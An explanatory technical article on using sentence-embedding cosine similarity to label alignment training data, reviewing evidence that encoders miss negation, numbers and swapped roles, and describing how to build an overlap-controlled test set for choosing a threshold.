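# Sentence Embedding Similarity as an Automatic Labeler for Alignment Data

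## What a similarity threshold decides in an alignment data pipeline

After its main training on text, a language model learns to behave as an assistant from a smaller, labeled dataset. The labels record whether an answer is correct, which of two responses is better, or whether an example is worth keeping. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so teams often use an automatic labeler, a procedure that assigns training labels without a human deciding each case. One of the simplest uses sentence embeddings. An encoder model turns each of two texts into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. A program then computes the texts' similarity from the angle between their vectors and counts the texts as a match if the similarity reaches a threshold that someone set in advance.

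Engineers build sentence encoders mainly to search, group and classify text. Using their similarity scores to label training data is more demanding, and whether the scores are good enough depends on what each encoder learned.

### From text to vector

An encoder splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through the layers of a neural network, which produce one vector for each token. To get a single vector for the whole text, *Giga-Embeddings* (Kolodin, Krasnoperov and colleagues, 2026) averages the token vectors and scales the result to length 1. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) appends an end-of-text token and takes the last layer's vector at that position. An encoder produces the same number of coordinates however long the text is. The smallest Qwen3 Embedding encoder produces 1,024 and the largest 4,096.

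Pooling alone does not place similar texts near each other. That is the job of contrastive training. Each training example consists of a query, one text that matches it (the positive) and several that do not (the negatives). The encoder yields a similarity *s* between the query and each candidate, and training adjusts the network to lower this loss, known as InfoNCE:

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) ]

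Here s⁺ is the similarity to the positive, the sum runs over all candidates including the positive, and the temperature τ is a small constant that magnifies differences in similarity. Kolodin and colleagues set it to 0.02. If the positive has a similarity of 0.80 and the only negative has 0.78, the fraction in the brackets is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the negative has 0.70 instead, the fraction rises to 0.993 and the loss drops below 0.01. Training therefore changes the model a lot when the two similarities are close and very little once the positive is well ahead.

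This loss depends only on the gap between the positive and negative scores, so a positive at 0.50 and a negative at 0.40 give the same value as 0.80 and 0.70. The loss therefore trains the encoder to rank candidates for one query. It does not ensure that a score of 0.80 means the same thing for different queries, even though a threshold depends on that absolute value.

The negatives matter just as much, because the encoder learns only the distinctions it needs to reject them. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) recommends using the other texts in the same training batch as negatives for efficiency, but warns that in large batches some of them are really matches. Most are about something else. Such easy negatives give a weak training signal, according to *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), and a model trained on them may fail on irrelevant passages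 that look plausible. Hard negatives, which look like matches but are not, address this problem. Kolodin and colleagues find theirs by running a search and taking texts from a set range of ranks. Such a search can return a negated copy of the right passage only if the searched texts already include one.

Zhang and colleagues count a document as a positive match if it is relevant to the query. By this standard, a question and the passage that answers it are a perfect match, though they do not mean the same thing, and sharing a topic does much to make a passage relevant. Training recipes also include other goals. The last training stage of Giga-Embeddings covers classification, clustering and semantic similarity as well as retrieval, and the Qwen3 encoders accept an instruction that states which kind of similarity to look for. The resulting score blends all these notions of a match.

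Training puts similar texts close together, but a labeler assumes the reverse, that texts with close vectors are similar. Nastase and Merlo (2025) tested that assumption in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* by computing several different vectors for the same sentence. In Electra and DeBERTa, the average of the token vectors was almost at a right angle to the vector of a special whole-sentence token, yet the two did about equally well on a benchmark of linguistic tasks. In RoBERTa, the vectors were close together but performed very differently. Nastase and Merlo conclude that cosine similarity picks up only shallow commonalities. All four models in the study were general pretrained models without contrastive training for sentence similarity, so the result is better read as a reason to question the assumption than as a measurement of current encoders.

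### The cosine and the threshold

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To compute it, multiply the vectors coordinate by coordinate, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

For u = (1, 2, 2) and v = (2, 1, 2), the products of the matching components are 2, 2 and 4, which add up to 8. Each vector has length √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, so the cosine is 8/9, or about 0.89, which corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees. Doubling v to (4, 2, 4) leaves the cosine unchanged because the sum of the products and the length of v both double.

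The labeling rule, with threshold t, is:

label = 1 if cos(u, v) ≥ t, otherwise 0

With the same texts and encoder, this pair gets the label 1 at t = 0.85 and 0 at t = 0.90. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but the arithmetic is the same.

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, but in practice scores can cluster near the top. In *Shaping Explanations*, Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) found that cosine was generally high between any two written explanations of exam questions, so they subtracted each explanation's similarity to an average vector before using the score. A cosine of 0.85 may be strong evidence of similarity for one encoder and one kind of text, and almost none for another. There is also no agreed cutoff. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) read the code of working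 systems and found cutoffs from 0.30 to 0.95.

### One prompt's way through the pipeline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic recipe in three steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimize the language model against that reward model. The data pipeline around these steps has more stages, which we will illustrate by following a single prompt through them: "What internal temperature makes chicken safe to eat?"

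The prompt arrives in a large collection. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented language model, lists public sets of user conversations such as WildChat among its sources. Other people will have asked about chicken too, so the next step removes duplicates. *CuratorKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for this kind of data, describes three deduplication tools: one for identical texts, one for texts that share most of their short character sequences, and one for texts whose embeddings are near neighbors. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) also lists embedding-based clustering as a deduplication method. This is the earliest point where a similarity score may stand in for a human label, with a threshold used in place of a person's judgment that the chicken question repeats an earlier one.

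Next, language models write responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests generating four to eight per prompt, using several models and varying the randomness, because comparing near-identical responses is uninformative. One response might give 165 °F, the US government's figure for poultry, and another might advise waiting until the juices run clear.

A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, with one labeled better ("chosen") and the other worse ("rejected"). The labels can come from a human annotator or an LLM judge, a language model prompted to assign a label or score. Some shortcuts don't involve reading the responses. For its reasoning model, the Olmo 3 team took the chosen response from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a much weaker model with 0.6 billion. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference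 Optimization* (2026) reports that one Olmo 3 preference stage included 125,000 pairs built this way and 125,000 judged by GPT-4.1. A similarity labeler offers another shortcut by comparing both responses with a reference answer and marking the closer one as chosen.

The pipeline then trains a reward model on the pairs. This is a language model with an added output that scores a response to a prompt with one number. In the standard form Lambert describes, the probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one is σ(r_c − r_r), where r_c and r_r are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The probability is 73 percent when the chosen response scores 1 point higher and 95 percent when it scores 3 points higher. Training raises this probability for every pair, including mislabeled ones.

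During reinforcement learning, the model writes new responses, and training tries to raise the reward each one receives. This reward can come from sources other than a reward model. For Olmo 3, algebra software compares mathematical answers with a reference, test cases check code, and an LLM judge compares some chat responses with a reference answer. Cosine similarity to the reference can replace the judge, but two teams that used it evidently didn't want to rely on it alone to judge correctness. Pappone and colleagues added a separate reward for an exactly correct final answer. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which trains a model to write consensus statements, adds an all-or-nothing reward for matching the majority position.

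Pipelines filter data at several points, where a similarity score can either decide the label or select samples for people to label. Zhang and colleagues used a similarity threshold as the label. They generated about 150 million synthetic text pairs to train their encoders, then sampled from these at random for a later stage and kept the pairs with a cosine above 0.7, about 12 million in all. In *Rufus-Air*, Amazon's published post-training recipe, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used embeddings to search their training data for leaked mathematics and knowledge benchmark problems, then checked every high-scoring sample by hand. This review confirmed 42 contaminated pairs in addition to the 26 found by an exhaustive search for shared eight-word phrases.

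### Four questions behind one label

The program computes the same similarity score at every stage, but the label may have to show whether two texts mean the same thing, whether an answer is correct, which response is better, or whether an item is redundant. These judgments depend on different relations between texts.

Sameness of meaning is the relation that cosine similarity fits most closely. "How hot does the inside of chicken have to get before I can eat it?" shares few words with the original prompt but means the same thing, so either could replace the other. Sameness of meaning is symmetric, and so is cosine similarity, so the score at least has the right form. However, a small edit such as adding "not" can reverse a prompt's meaning while barely changing its vector.

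Correctness depends on whether a reply agrees with the reference answer on the point in question, and the rest of the reply can vary. Suppose the reference answer is a paragraph about cooking poultry that mentions 165 °F. The reply "165 °F" is correct, although it leaves out nearly everything in the paragraph. A reply that copies the paragraph but changes the figure to 145 °F is wrong. If the score follows overall resemblance, the wrong reply scores higher than the right one, so no threshold can accept the right reply and reject the wrong one.

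The relation also has a direction, since the reference has to support the answer, not the reverse. A natural language inference (NLI) model has this form, classifying whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral to another. Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, illustrate it with a summary of the Apollo 11 mission. The model should label a version that moves the landing to Mars as a contradiction, a faithful paraphrase as entailment, and a remark about airline safety as neutral. They expect a good embedding to place the paraphrase closer to the original than the Mars version, but they give no scores for this example. They also note that embedding similarity does not directly address factual accuracy.

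A preference orders two responses, so if A is better than B, then B is not better than A. The similarity between two responses cannot express this order, because cos(A, B) always equals cos(B, A). For example, suppose two responses both give 165 °F as the safe temperature for chicken, but one adds where to put the thermometer and the other adds three paragraphs on the history of poultry farming. Most people would prefer the first, but the similarity between the two doesn't show which is better. Labeling a preference therefore requires a third text as a reference, and the label records which response is closer to it. Closeness to the reference measures quality only if every departure from it makes a response worse.

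Redundancy depends on the rest of the collection and its purpose, so it cannot be judged from the two texts alone. "What internal temperature makes turkey safe to eat?" is a different question with the same answer. A team with 40,000 cooking questions might well drop it, but a team that wants its model to keep different meats apart would keep it. The second team might even keep plain paraphrases so that the model learns to answer consistently however a user words the question.

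### Why teams choose cosine

Much of the appeal of labeling by embedding similarity is its low cost. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates that a human comparison costs $2 to $5, and that an LLM judge costs about a tenth of that and agrees with humans 85 to 90 percent of the time. By these rules of thumb, 100,000 comparisons would cost $200,000 to $500,000 with people and $20,000 to $50,000 with a judge. Kolodin and colleagues measured their largest encoder at 112,600 tokens per second on inputs of 512 tokens. At that rate, it would take just under an hour to encode 800,000 responses of 500 tokens each, the top of the guide's range for a full project.

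The advantage grows when every prompt has to be compared with every other. A set of 100,000 prompts contains about five billion pairs. An encoder processes each prompt once, and comparing the resulting embeddings is just multiplication, most of which a good index can skip. An LLM judge or a cross-encoder (a model that reads both texts together) has to run separately on every pair.

Similarity labels are also reproducible, because the same encoder gives the same text the same vector, apart from rounding. A judge's verdict can change from run to run, and Rudd and colleagues list biases toward long answers, a position in the prompt and the judge's own output. An encoder also needs no judging prompt, although encoders that accept instructions require a little of the same design work. Pappone and colleagues used an encoder with 600 million parameters for their reward and describe it as orders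 of magnitude faster and cheaper than a judge.

Sometimes the score does track what a team cares about. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) uses cosine similarity to tell whether two solutions to a mathematics problem follow the same approach. To check this, an LLM judge labeled pairs of solutions to 60 competition problems, and its labels matched the cosine ranking on 83.9 percent of the pairs. However, the pairs came only from the most similar and least similar thirds for each problem, which leaves out the middle third, where a threshold is hardest to apply. The judge found different approaches in 90.6 percent of the low-similarity pairs but the same approach in only 77.2 percent of the high-similarity ones. By the judge's labels, a rule that called every pair in the top third a match would therefore have been wrong more than one time in five.

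## Testing an encoder on negation, numbers and swapped roles

Two solutions to a mathematics problem can differ in dozens of ways, so it is hard to tell from a wrong label which difference the encoder missed. Researchers therefore use minimal pairs, in which one small edit changes a sentence's meaning, and compare the embeddings of the two versions. Inserting "not" into "Chicken is safe to eat at 165 °F" gives one pair, and changing 165 to 145 gives another.

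### What such a test can show

Most studies run a ranking test. The encoder embeds an original sentence, a paraphrase that keeps its meaning, and an edited version, often called a foil, that changes its meaning. The encoder passes if the paraphrase has a higher cosine similarity to the original than the foil does.

A labeler needs an encoder that does more than pass this ranking test, because it applies one threshold to every sentence. Suppose the paraphrase of one sentence scores 0.90 and its foil 0.85, while for another sentence the scores are 0.80 and 0.75. The encoder ranks both pairs correctly, but any threshold low enough to accept the paraphrase at 0.80 also accepts the foil at 0.85. AUROC is a better measure for a labeler because it also compares scores across sentences. It is the chance that a random positive (here a paraphrase) scores above a random negative (a foil), and 0.5 means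 the score carries no information. In the example, the paraphrase scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75 although the ranking accuracy is 100 percent.

An encoder's failures on this test predict its labeling performance more reliably than its successes do. If the encoder ranks the foil above the paraphrase for a given sentence, no similarity threshold can accept the paraphrase and reject the foil.

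An encoder may fail a test because the edit left almost no trace in the vector, or because the trace is there but too small to affect the cosine much. Take the vectors (10, 10, 1) and (10, 10, −1), and suppose the last coordinate is negative whenever a sentence contains a negation. Their cosine is 199/201, or about 0.99, so almost any threshold would call the sentences a match. A program that checked only the last coordinate would always tell them apart. Researchers look for such information by training a probe, a small model that tries to predict a property from the vectors. If the probe succeeds where cosine fails, a team can keep its encoder and change how it compares the vectors. If the probe fails too, the team probably needs to retrain its encoder or choose a different one.

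### Negation and antonyms

In an early ranking test, Zhu, Li and de Melo (2018, *Exploring Semantic Properties of Sentence Embeddings*) made two versions of each sentence, one with a synonym for the verb and one with "not" inserted, and checked which was closer to the original. A simple average of word vectors placed the synonym version closer only 13 percent of the time, since adding "not" barely changes the average. InferSent, an encoder trained on natural language inference (NLI) data, did so 91 percent of the time. But even InferSent's mean cosine was 0.89 for negated sentences and 0.95 for synonyms, which leaves little room for a threshold between them.

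*It Is Not Easy To Detect Paraphrases* (Vahtola, Creutz and Tiedemann, 2022) introduced a harder benchmark, SemAntoNeg, with 3,152 items. Each item offers three rewordings of a sentence, only one of which keeps the meaning. For "I'm guilty", the options are "I'm innocent", "I'm not guilty" and "I'm not innocent". The right option combines a negation with an antonym, so its wording differs most from the original. A low score therefore partly reflects sensitivity to wording.

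Random guessing scores 33.3 percent. Scores for 114 encoders ranged from almost zero to 93.6 percent. The most downloaded encoder in its library at the time, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, scored 1.9 percent. A score that far below chance means the encoder systematically ranks a sentence with the opposite meaning first. Encoders trained on NLI data did best, including the top scorer, a version of RoBERTa.

*Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (Chiang, Chuang and colleagues, 2023) shows the influence of training data even more clearly. It introduces HEROS, a set of minimal pairs made from 1,000 Reddit comments. Each comment has six edited versions, including one with a synonym and one with an antonym, both chosen by hand, and two with negations. For each of 60 encoders, the researchers computed the average cosine similarity between the original comments and each type of edit,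 adjusted for how similar random sentences are under that encoder.

Three encoders in the study share the same base network, MPNet, and differ mainly in their later training data:

| Training data | Synonym | Antonym | Negated main verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | 0.934 | 0.870 | 0.947 |
| Paraphrases, including NLI pairs | 0.934 | 0.727 | 0.707 |
| A mix of 32 datasets | 0.922 | 0.849 | 0.914 |

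The encoder trained on questions and answers gives negated sentences a higher average score than sentences with a synonym. Chiang and colleagues explain that such data matches questions with valid answers, and a negated answer may still be valid. They attribute the paraphrase encoder's much lower scores for negation to the NLI pairs in its training data, where contradictions serve as hard negatives. NLI pairs make up only 0.24 percent of the mixed data, and the encoder trained on it lacks most of this sensitivity to negation.

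These averages are closer to what a labeler needs than a ranking score, because they show where each kind of edit falls on one scale, but they don't give an error rate. The number of wrong labels depends on how much the groups overlap, and averages of 0.93 and 0.71 could come from groups that hardly overlap or from groups that overlap a lot. *ALIGN-SIM* (Mahajan, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) addressed part of this problem by requiring a paraphrase to score higher than a version with an antonym or jumbled words by a minimum difference in cosine similarity. None of the 13 encoders tested met all five criteria, although most did well on a popular benchmark of classification tasks.

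### A wider range of edits

*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) builds foils in four steps. A parser turns a sentence into a graph that records who does what to whom. A rule then changes one part of the graph, for example by attaching a negation to a verb or swapping two participants. A generator turns the altered graph back into a sentence, which is kept only if an NLI model labels it a contradiction of the original with more than 90 percent confidence. Two people checked 200 of the remaining pairs and found that the meaning had changed in 98 to 100 percent of them, though the new sentence was often less fluent.

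Each foil accompanies an original sentence and its paraphrase, taken from one of two existing collections. In the first, the paraphrases share most of their words with the originals. Their average Jaccard index, the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across the two texts, is 0.90. ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases in the second collection, where the average index is 0.40. This difference in wording has a large effect on ranking accuracy, which averages 92 percent across the study's 29 encoders on the first collection and 58 percent on the second. Guessing would give 50 percent on either.

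The second collection is the better guide for labeling because two people or two language models rarely express an idea in nearly the same words. The best encoder on it, sentence-t5-large, ranked the paraphrase first in 82 percent of cases and had an AUROC of 0.79. The median AUROC was 0.57. Six encoders scored below 0.5, which means that a random foil was more likely to score above a random paraphrase than below it.

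Li and colleagues break the results down by type of edit, giving 29 percent for negation, 31 for antonyms, 21 for role swaps, 10 for removed details and 9 for replacing a word with a more general one. They conclude that negation and antonyms are hard to capture. The five figures add up to 100, and the discussion treats them as shares of all errors, so they depend on how many items of each type the test contains. Negations make up 37 percent of the larger collection and role swaps only 15 percent. Together with the average accuracy, these proportions suggest that the foil got the higher similarity score in roughly a third of the negations, two fifths of the antonyms and half of the role swaps. By these rough estimates, role swaps are harder than negation.

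Training on NLI data again seems to help. According to Chiang and colleagues, the sentence-t5 encoders learned from NLI pairs as well as questions and answers, and the largest of them had the lowest score in HEROS for a negated main verb. Sentence-t5-large also came first in Sentence Smith, and its lead isn't explained solely by the NLI model that selected the foils, though that model could favor encoders trained on NLI data. When Li and colleagues ran a second version with foils that the filter had labeled neutral with only moderate confidence, sentence-t5-large stayed first and the ranking of the encoders hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.91).

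General benchmark rankings are a weaker guide than direct tests. Of the encoders in Sentence Smith, cde-small-v1 ranked highest on MTEB, a large collection of embedding tasks, but came 19th of 29 on the foils. In HEROS, two encoders had almost identical averages on standard similarity benchmarks, 81.07 and 81.12, but their average similarity scores for sentences with a negated main verb were 0.88 and 0.73.

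### Negation under a fixed threshold

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from US federal regulations, a 44-word sentence stating that additional funding "may be available" for a grants program. Changing this phrase to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98. No threshold would accept the near-paraphrase and reject the negation, and a threshold of 0.97 would do the reverse.

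The scores match the number of inserted words, two in the first case and one in the second. The example is only a single sentence, and the encoder, SONAR, dates from 2023. The meaning is also less clearly reversed than it looks, since funding that may be available may also be unavailable. Still, an applicant would plan differently depending on which version they read.

The same work includes a larger test that uses thresholds. A language model rewrote the second sentence of thousands of pairs from the regulations, either keeping the meaning or contradicting or distorting it. In one of the methods they tried, Kersting and colleagues embedded each pair and looked up the closest pair in the original text. They labeled a pair faithful if the cosine distance was small and altered if it was large, and left the half of the cases in between undecided. Among the decided cases, the method labeled 1,185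 of 4,751 altered pairs (about 25 percent) as faithful, but only 6 of 10,606 faithful pairs as altered. Many of the alterations were more drastic than an added "not", so the method would probably miss small edits more often. Missed alterations are the more serious error for a labeler that uses high similarity to confirm that two texts agree.

### Numbers

Changing a number can matter as much as adding a negation, and it leaves every word in place. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tests this with EmbedNum-1K, a set of 1,000 finance questions. Each question sets a numeric condition and comes with two answers that differ only in their number. If the question asks which stocks have a price-to-earnings ratio above 200, the right answer might give a stock with a ratio of 220 and the wrong one a ratio of 180. Half the questions ask for values above a limit and half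 for values below it. The encoder passes if it places the right answer closer to the question than the wrong one.

Deng and colleagues also made 17 variants of the set with the numbers in other formats, and ran all of them through 13 encoders. The average accuracy was 0.54, against 0.5 by chance. Encoders built on large language models averaged 0.56 and smaller ones 0.51. An encoder adapted to financial text did not clearly beat the general one it came from. The number format made a larger difference:

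| Number format | Example | Average accuracy (%) | Best encoder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenths | 0.8 | 61.6 | 74.2 |
| Percent sign | 8% | 59.7 | 69.9 |
| One digit | 8 | 55.9 | 62.5 |
| Integers from 1 to 999 | 235 | 51.9 | 53.7 |
| Two decimal places | 8.67 | 51.1 | 53.8 |
| Four digits | 3035 | 50.0 | 52.3 |

With 1,000 questions, one standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so most results in the lower half of the table are hard to tell from guessing. The chicken temperatures, 165 and 145, are in the three-digit format, where the average was 50.6 percent.

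Part of the difficulty may come from how encoders split numbers into tokens. A number like 1,100 can reach the network as "1", a comma and "100", which obscures its size. But writing numbers out as words, which avoids much of this splitting, helped only slightly. The surrounding text also matters. When Deng and colleagues shortened the questions to the form "Which number is above 200?" and the answers to bare numbers, most encoders improved. They also used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 encoder to embed 1,000 sentences that were identical except for the size of a shareholding, from 1 to 1,000. The cosines between neighboring values clustered near 1, far more than for the bare numbers. Some of this similarity is appropriate because 500 and 501 are close, but a labeler that checks exact answers has to separate them.

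EmbedNum-1K requires an encoder to score answers by whether they satisfy an inequality, which has little to do with labeling. A score that tracked numeric distance perfectly would still fail, because 220 and 180 are equally far from 200. A labeler that compares a reply with a reference answer only needs to score equal quantities higher than different ones. Accuracy on EmbedNum-1K was markedly higher for "above" questions than for "below" ones, which would fit a general bias toward larger numbers.

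The study also doesn't establish whether the vectors lack information about the numbers or whether cosine similarity just doesn't reflect it. Deng and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the number in each answer, but they report adjusted R² values from 1.01 to 4.98, when a perfect fit would give 1. Such values can arise when the vectors have more coordinates than the test has examples, and they aren't reliable evidence of what the vectors contain.

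### Physical measurements

*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) addresses both problems using short phrases such as "5 meters". Measurements have a correct order of similarity, since 5 meters is closer to 6 meters than to 9. The test covers lengths, masses, volumes and times over several ranges, including values up to 100,000, negative numbers and scientific notation. For each phrase, it ranks the others by true distance and by cosine, then measures how well the two rankings agree using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The result is multiplied by 100, so random scores give 0 and perfect agreement gives 100.

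The best of 24 encoders, multilingual-e5-large-instruct, scored 50.3, which means that it ordered about three in four pairs correctly. The average score was 35.8, or 68 percent of pairs. Larger encoders were not clearly better. The Qwen3 encoders with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 38.4, 39.5 and 37.2, all below the older and much smaller all-mpnet-base-v2, which scored 43.2.

Many of the errors depend on how the numbers look. In the two encoders that Opitz and Michail examined most closely, "2.5 meters" was more similar to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". The smallest Qwen3 encoder gave "nine liters" a low similarity to every volume in digits, including "9 liters". Equal quantities in different units, such as 1 meter and 100 centimeters, did not reliably score close to 1 either. This could cause problems when checking a cooking answer. If the correct temperature is 165 °F, the wrong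 answer 145 °F looks much like it, while 74 °C, which is the same temperature to the nearest degree, looks quite different. The study did not include temperatures, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

Opitz and Michail also trained a linear probe, which could learn which coordinates matter for quantity, whereas cosine gives every coordinate the same fixed role. They trained it on the absolute differences between pairs of vectors and tested it on held-out pairs. On average, it raised τ by only 3 points, from 33.4 to 36.4. One encoder, e5-large-v2, gained 12 points, so its vectors contained some information about quantities that cosine had missed. Others scored lower than before, and none ended above 52. For most of these encoders, then, reweighting the coordinates would not make a similarity labeler reliable on quantities. The vectors might still contain more information about quantities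 in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

### Swapped roles and word order

Swapping two people in a sentence changes the order of the words but not the words themselves. Zhu and colleagues compared sentences like "Lilly loves Imogen" with their passive form, which keeps the meaning, and with the swapped version, "Imogen loves Lilly". An encoder should rate the passive as closer to the original. Three methods based on averaging word vectors scored 0 percent on this test, and the other two scored 5 and 2 percent. The 2 percent was for InferSent, which had done so well on negation. Its mean cosine with the original was 0.98 for swapped sentences and only 0.94 for passive ones, so an encoder can be sensitive to one kind of edit and almost insensitive to another.

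Jina AI, which develops encoders, published a more recent example from its own jina-embeddings-v3. A search for a flight from Berlin to Amsterdam and a search for a flight from Amsterdam to Berlin had a cosine of 0.9884. With another encoder, bge-base-en-v1.5, "Coffee tastes better than tea" and its reverse had a cosine of 0.97, although they use the same words to express opposite opinions.

Averaging the token vectors ignores their order, but this doesn't fully explain why encoders give scrambled sentences high similarity scores. bge-base-en-v1.5 uses the vector of a single special token, and it still gave a cosine of 0.93 between a statement about Germany's capital and a scrambled version of it. Jina AI suspects that contrastive training erases some of the sentence structure that language models learn earlier. Larger versions of the same encoder, up to 335 million parameters, were only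 slightly more sensitive to shuffled words, whereas fine-tuning on edited sentences lowered the scores more clearly.

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, looked inside language models for information about thematic roles, which distinguish the one who acts (the agent) from the one acted upon (the patient). They wrote 94 simple sentences and four versions of each, so that roles and grammar could vary separately. For "The lawyer saved the author", the versions are:

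| Version | Roles | Grammar | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attorney rescued the writer | Same | Same | Near-synonyms |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | Same | Passive | Same |
| The author saved the lawyer | Swapped | Same | Same |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | Swapped | Passive | Near-synonyms |

The most important comparison is between the second and third versions, which both keep the original's main words. If the similarity reflects meaning, the passive sentence should be closer to the original than the swapped one. In BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, the swapped sentence was closer. It was even closer than the first version, which keeps both roles and grammar but changes the words. But when 120 people rated the same kinds of pairs, they judged the passive sentence more similar than the swapped one.

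Denning and colleagues then searched for role information that the overall cosine might miss. They wrote 1,200 sentences about one person giving something to another, using 12 sentence structures, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to more roundabout forms. They trained linear classifiers on pairs of sentence vectors to tell whether the roles matched or were reversed, and tested them on structures absent from training. Most classifiers stayed below 0.6 accuracy, where chance is 0.5. The best, on one layer of GPT-2, did somewhat better, but its results varied widely across structures.

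The attention heads, which determine how strongly the model draws on each word when it updates its representation of another, gave a different result. A classifier given the attention weights of one BERT head could tell matching from reversed roles with 0.79 accuracy. In that head, the verb attended more to the agent than to the patient in most sentence structures. So BERT represents who did what to whom at some point, but little of this reaches the sentence vector in a form that a linear classifier can use, and the vector is all that a similarity labeler receives.

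The four models were language models without contrastive training, so sentence encoders may score differently. The Sentence Smith foils suggest that encoders share the weakness, since trained encoders ranked roughly half of the role swaps above the paraphrase. However, some of those swaps are odd sentences because the procedure exchanges two randomly chosen parts of the graph.

### Results by type of edit

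Most of these tests use single English sentences or short phrases, but many responses in alignment data are hundreds of words long and contain several claims. The table lists the main results and what each test does not cover.

| Edit | Kind of test | Best result | Typical result | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Ranking (Vahtola and colleagues; Li and colleagues) | 93.6% with three options | Foil wins in about a third of cases (estimate) | Error rates at a fixed threshold for an added "not" |
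| Antonym | Average scores (Chiang and colleagues); ranking (Li and colleagues) | 0.65 for antonyms, 0.94 for synonyms | Foil wins in about two fifths of cases (estimate) | How far the scores of the two groups overlap |
| Number in an answer | Ranking (Deng and colleagues) | 74.2%, for tenths | 54% across formats | Matching a reference number; topics other than finance |
| Physical measurement | Ranking (Opitz and Michail) | τ of 50.3 | τ of 35.8 | Temperatures; measurements inside full answers |
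| Swapped roles | Ranking (Li and colleagues) | 82% over all edits; no separate figure for swaps | Foil wins in about half of cases (estimate) | Trained encoders on Denning's controlled sentences |
| Reversed direction | Single example (Jina AI) | No comparison across encoders | Cosine of 0.988 | A large set of pairs with many encoders |

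## Building a fair test set and choosing a threshold

A team that plans to label data by similarity needs to test its own encoder on its own kind of text. The test can give a badly wrong answer if the team just gathers some pairs that agree in meaning and some that don't, then checks whether cosine similarity separates them. Frias twice had to drop a headline claim for this reason while auditing similarity checks in software for AI agents.

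### How wording gets tied to the label

People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but they change nearly all the words when they restate it. Most writers would reverse "Always wash your hands after touching raw chicken" by replacing "always" with "never", and restate it by writing a new sentence. In Frias's texts, natural reversals had a Jaccard index of about 0.72 with the original, compared with about 0.06 for full restatements.

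In a test set made of these two kinds of pairs, lexical overlap is a confounder because it is high in all the opposites and low in all the agreements. A score that only counted shared words would rank every opposite above every agreement, giving an AUROC of 0.

Frias simulated such a set with 10 reversals and 10 restatements for each of two tasks, and ran nine encoder configurations on it (seven encoders, two of them with more than one setting). The AUROC was 0.000 in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, and at most 0.040 in the rest. Random scores would give about 0.5, so these encoders appeared to do much worse than chance.

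The same flaw produced one of the dropped claims, that reversing a sentence moves its embedding less than restating it does. In all 180 comparisons, restating moved the embedding 2.6 to 10.3 times as far as reversing. But when Frias compared reversals and restatements with equal overlap, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

The formula for cosine shows how this can happen even when an encoder registers the reversal perfectly. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, criticize researchers who treat cosine as a direct measure of a concept without checking what else affects it. They imagine an embedding with two parts: **c** holds the property of interest, and **z** holds everything else, such as topic and style. The cosine of two texts is then

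cos = (c₁ · c₂ + z₁ · z₂) / (√(‖c₁‖² + ‖z₁‖²) √(‖c₂‖² + ‖z₂‖²))

Suppose **c** has length 1 and **z** has length 3 in every text. A reversal flips **c** and leaves **z** unchanged, so the cosine is (−1 + 9)/10 = 0.80. A restatement keeps **c** but turns **z** by, say, 60 degrees, so the cosine is (1 + 4.5)/10 = 0.55. The reversal scores higher because **z** is so much longer than **c**. Real embeddings don't divide this neatly, but any encoder that weights wording heavily will behave similarly.

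### One sentence in four versions

The way out is to vary meaning and overlap separately. Frias used a 2 × 2 design, in which every original sentence (the anchor) has four variants: same or opposite decision, with high or low overlap. Here is an invented example for the anchor "Always wash your hands after touching raw chicken", with each variant's Jaccard index in brackets:

| | High overlap | Low overlap |
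|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Always wash your hands after handling raw chicken. (0.78) | People who handle uncooked poultry should soap their hands afterwards. (0.06) |
| Opposite decision | Never wash your hands after touching raw chicken. (0.78) | People who handle uncooked poultry shouldn't soap their hands afterwards. (0.06) |

Each variant on the left shares seven words with the anchor, out of nine distinct words in the pair. Each variant on the right shares only one word, "hands", out of 17.

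The naive test compares the bottom left cell with the top right one, while the fair test compares the two cells within each column, where word overlap doesn't predict the label. A program that only counted shared words would score both cells in a column the same, and since ties count as half, its AUROC would be 0.5. Combining the results from the two columns gives a stratified AUROC.

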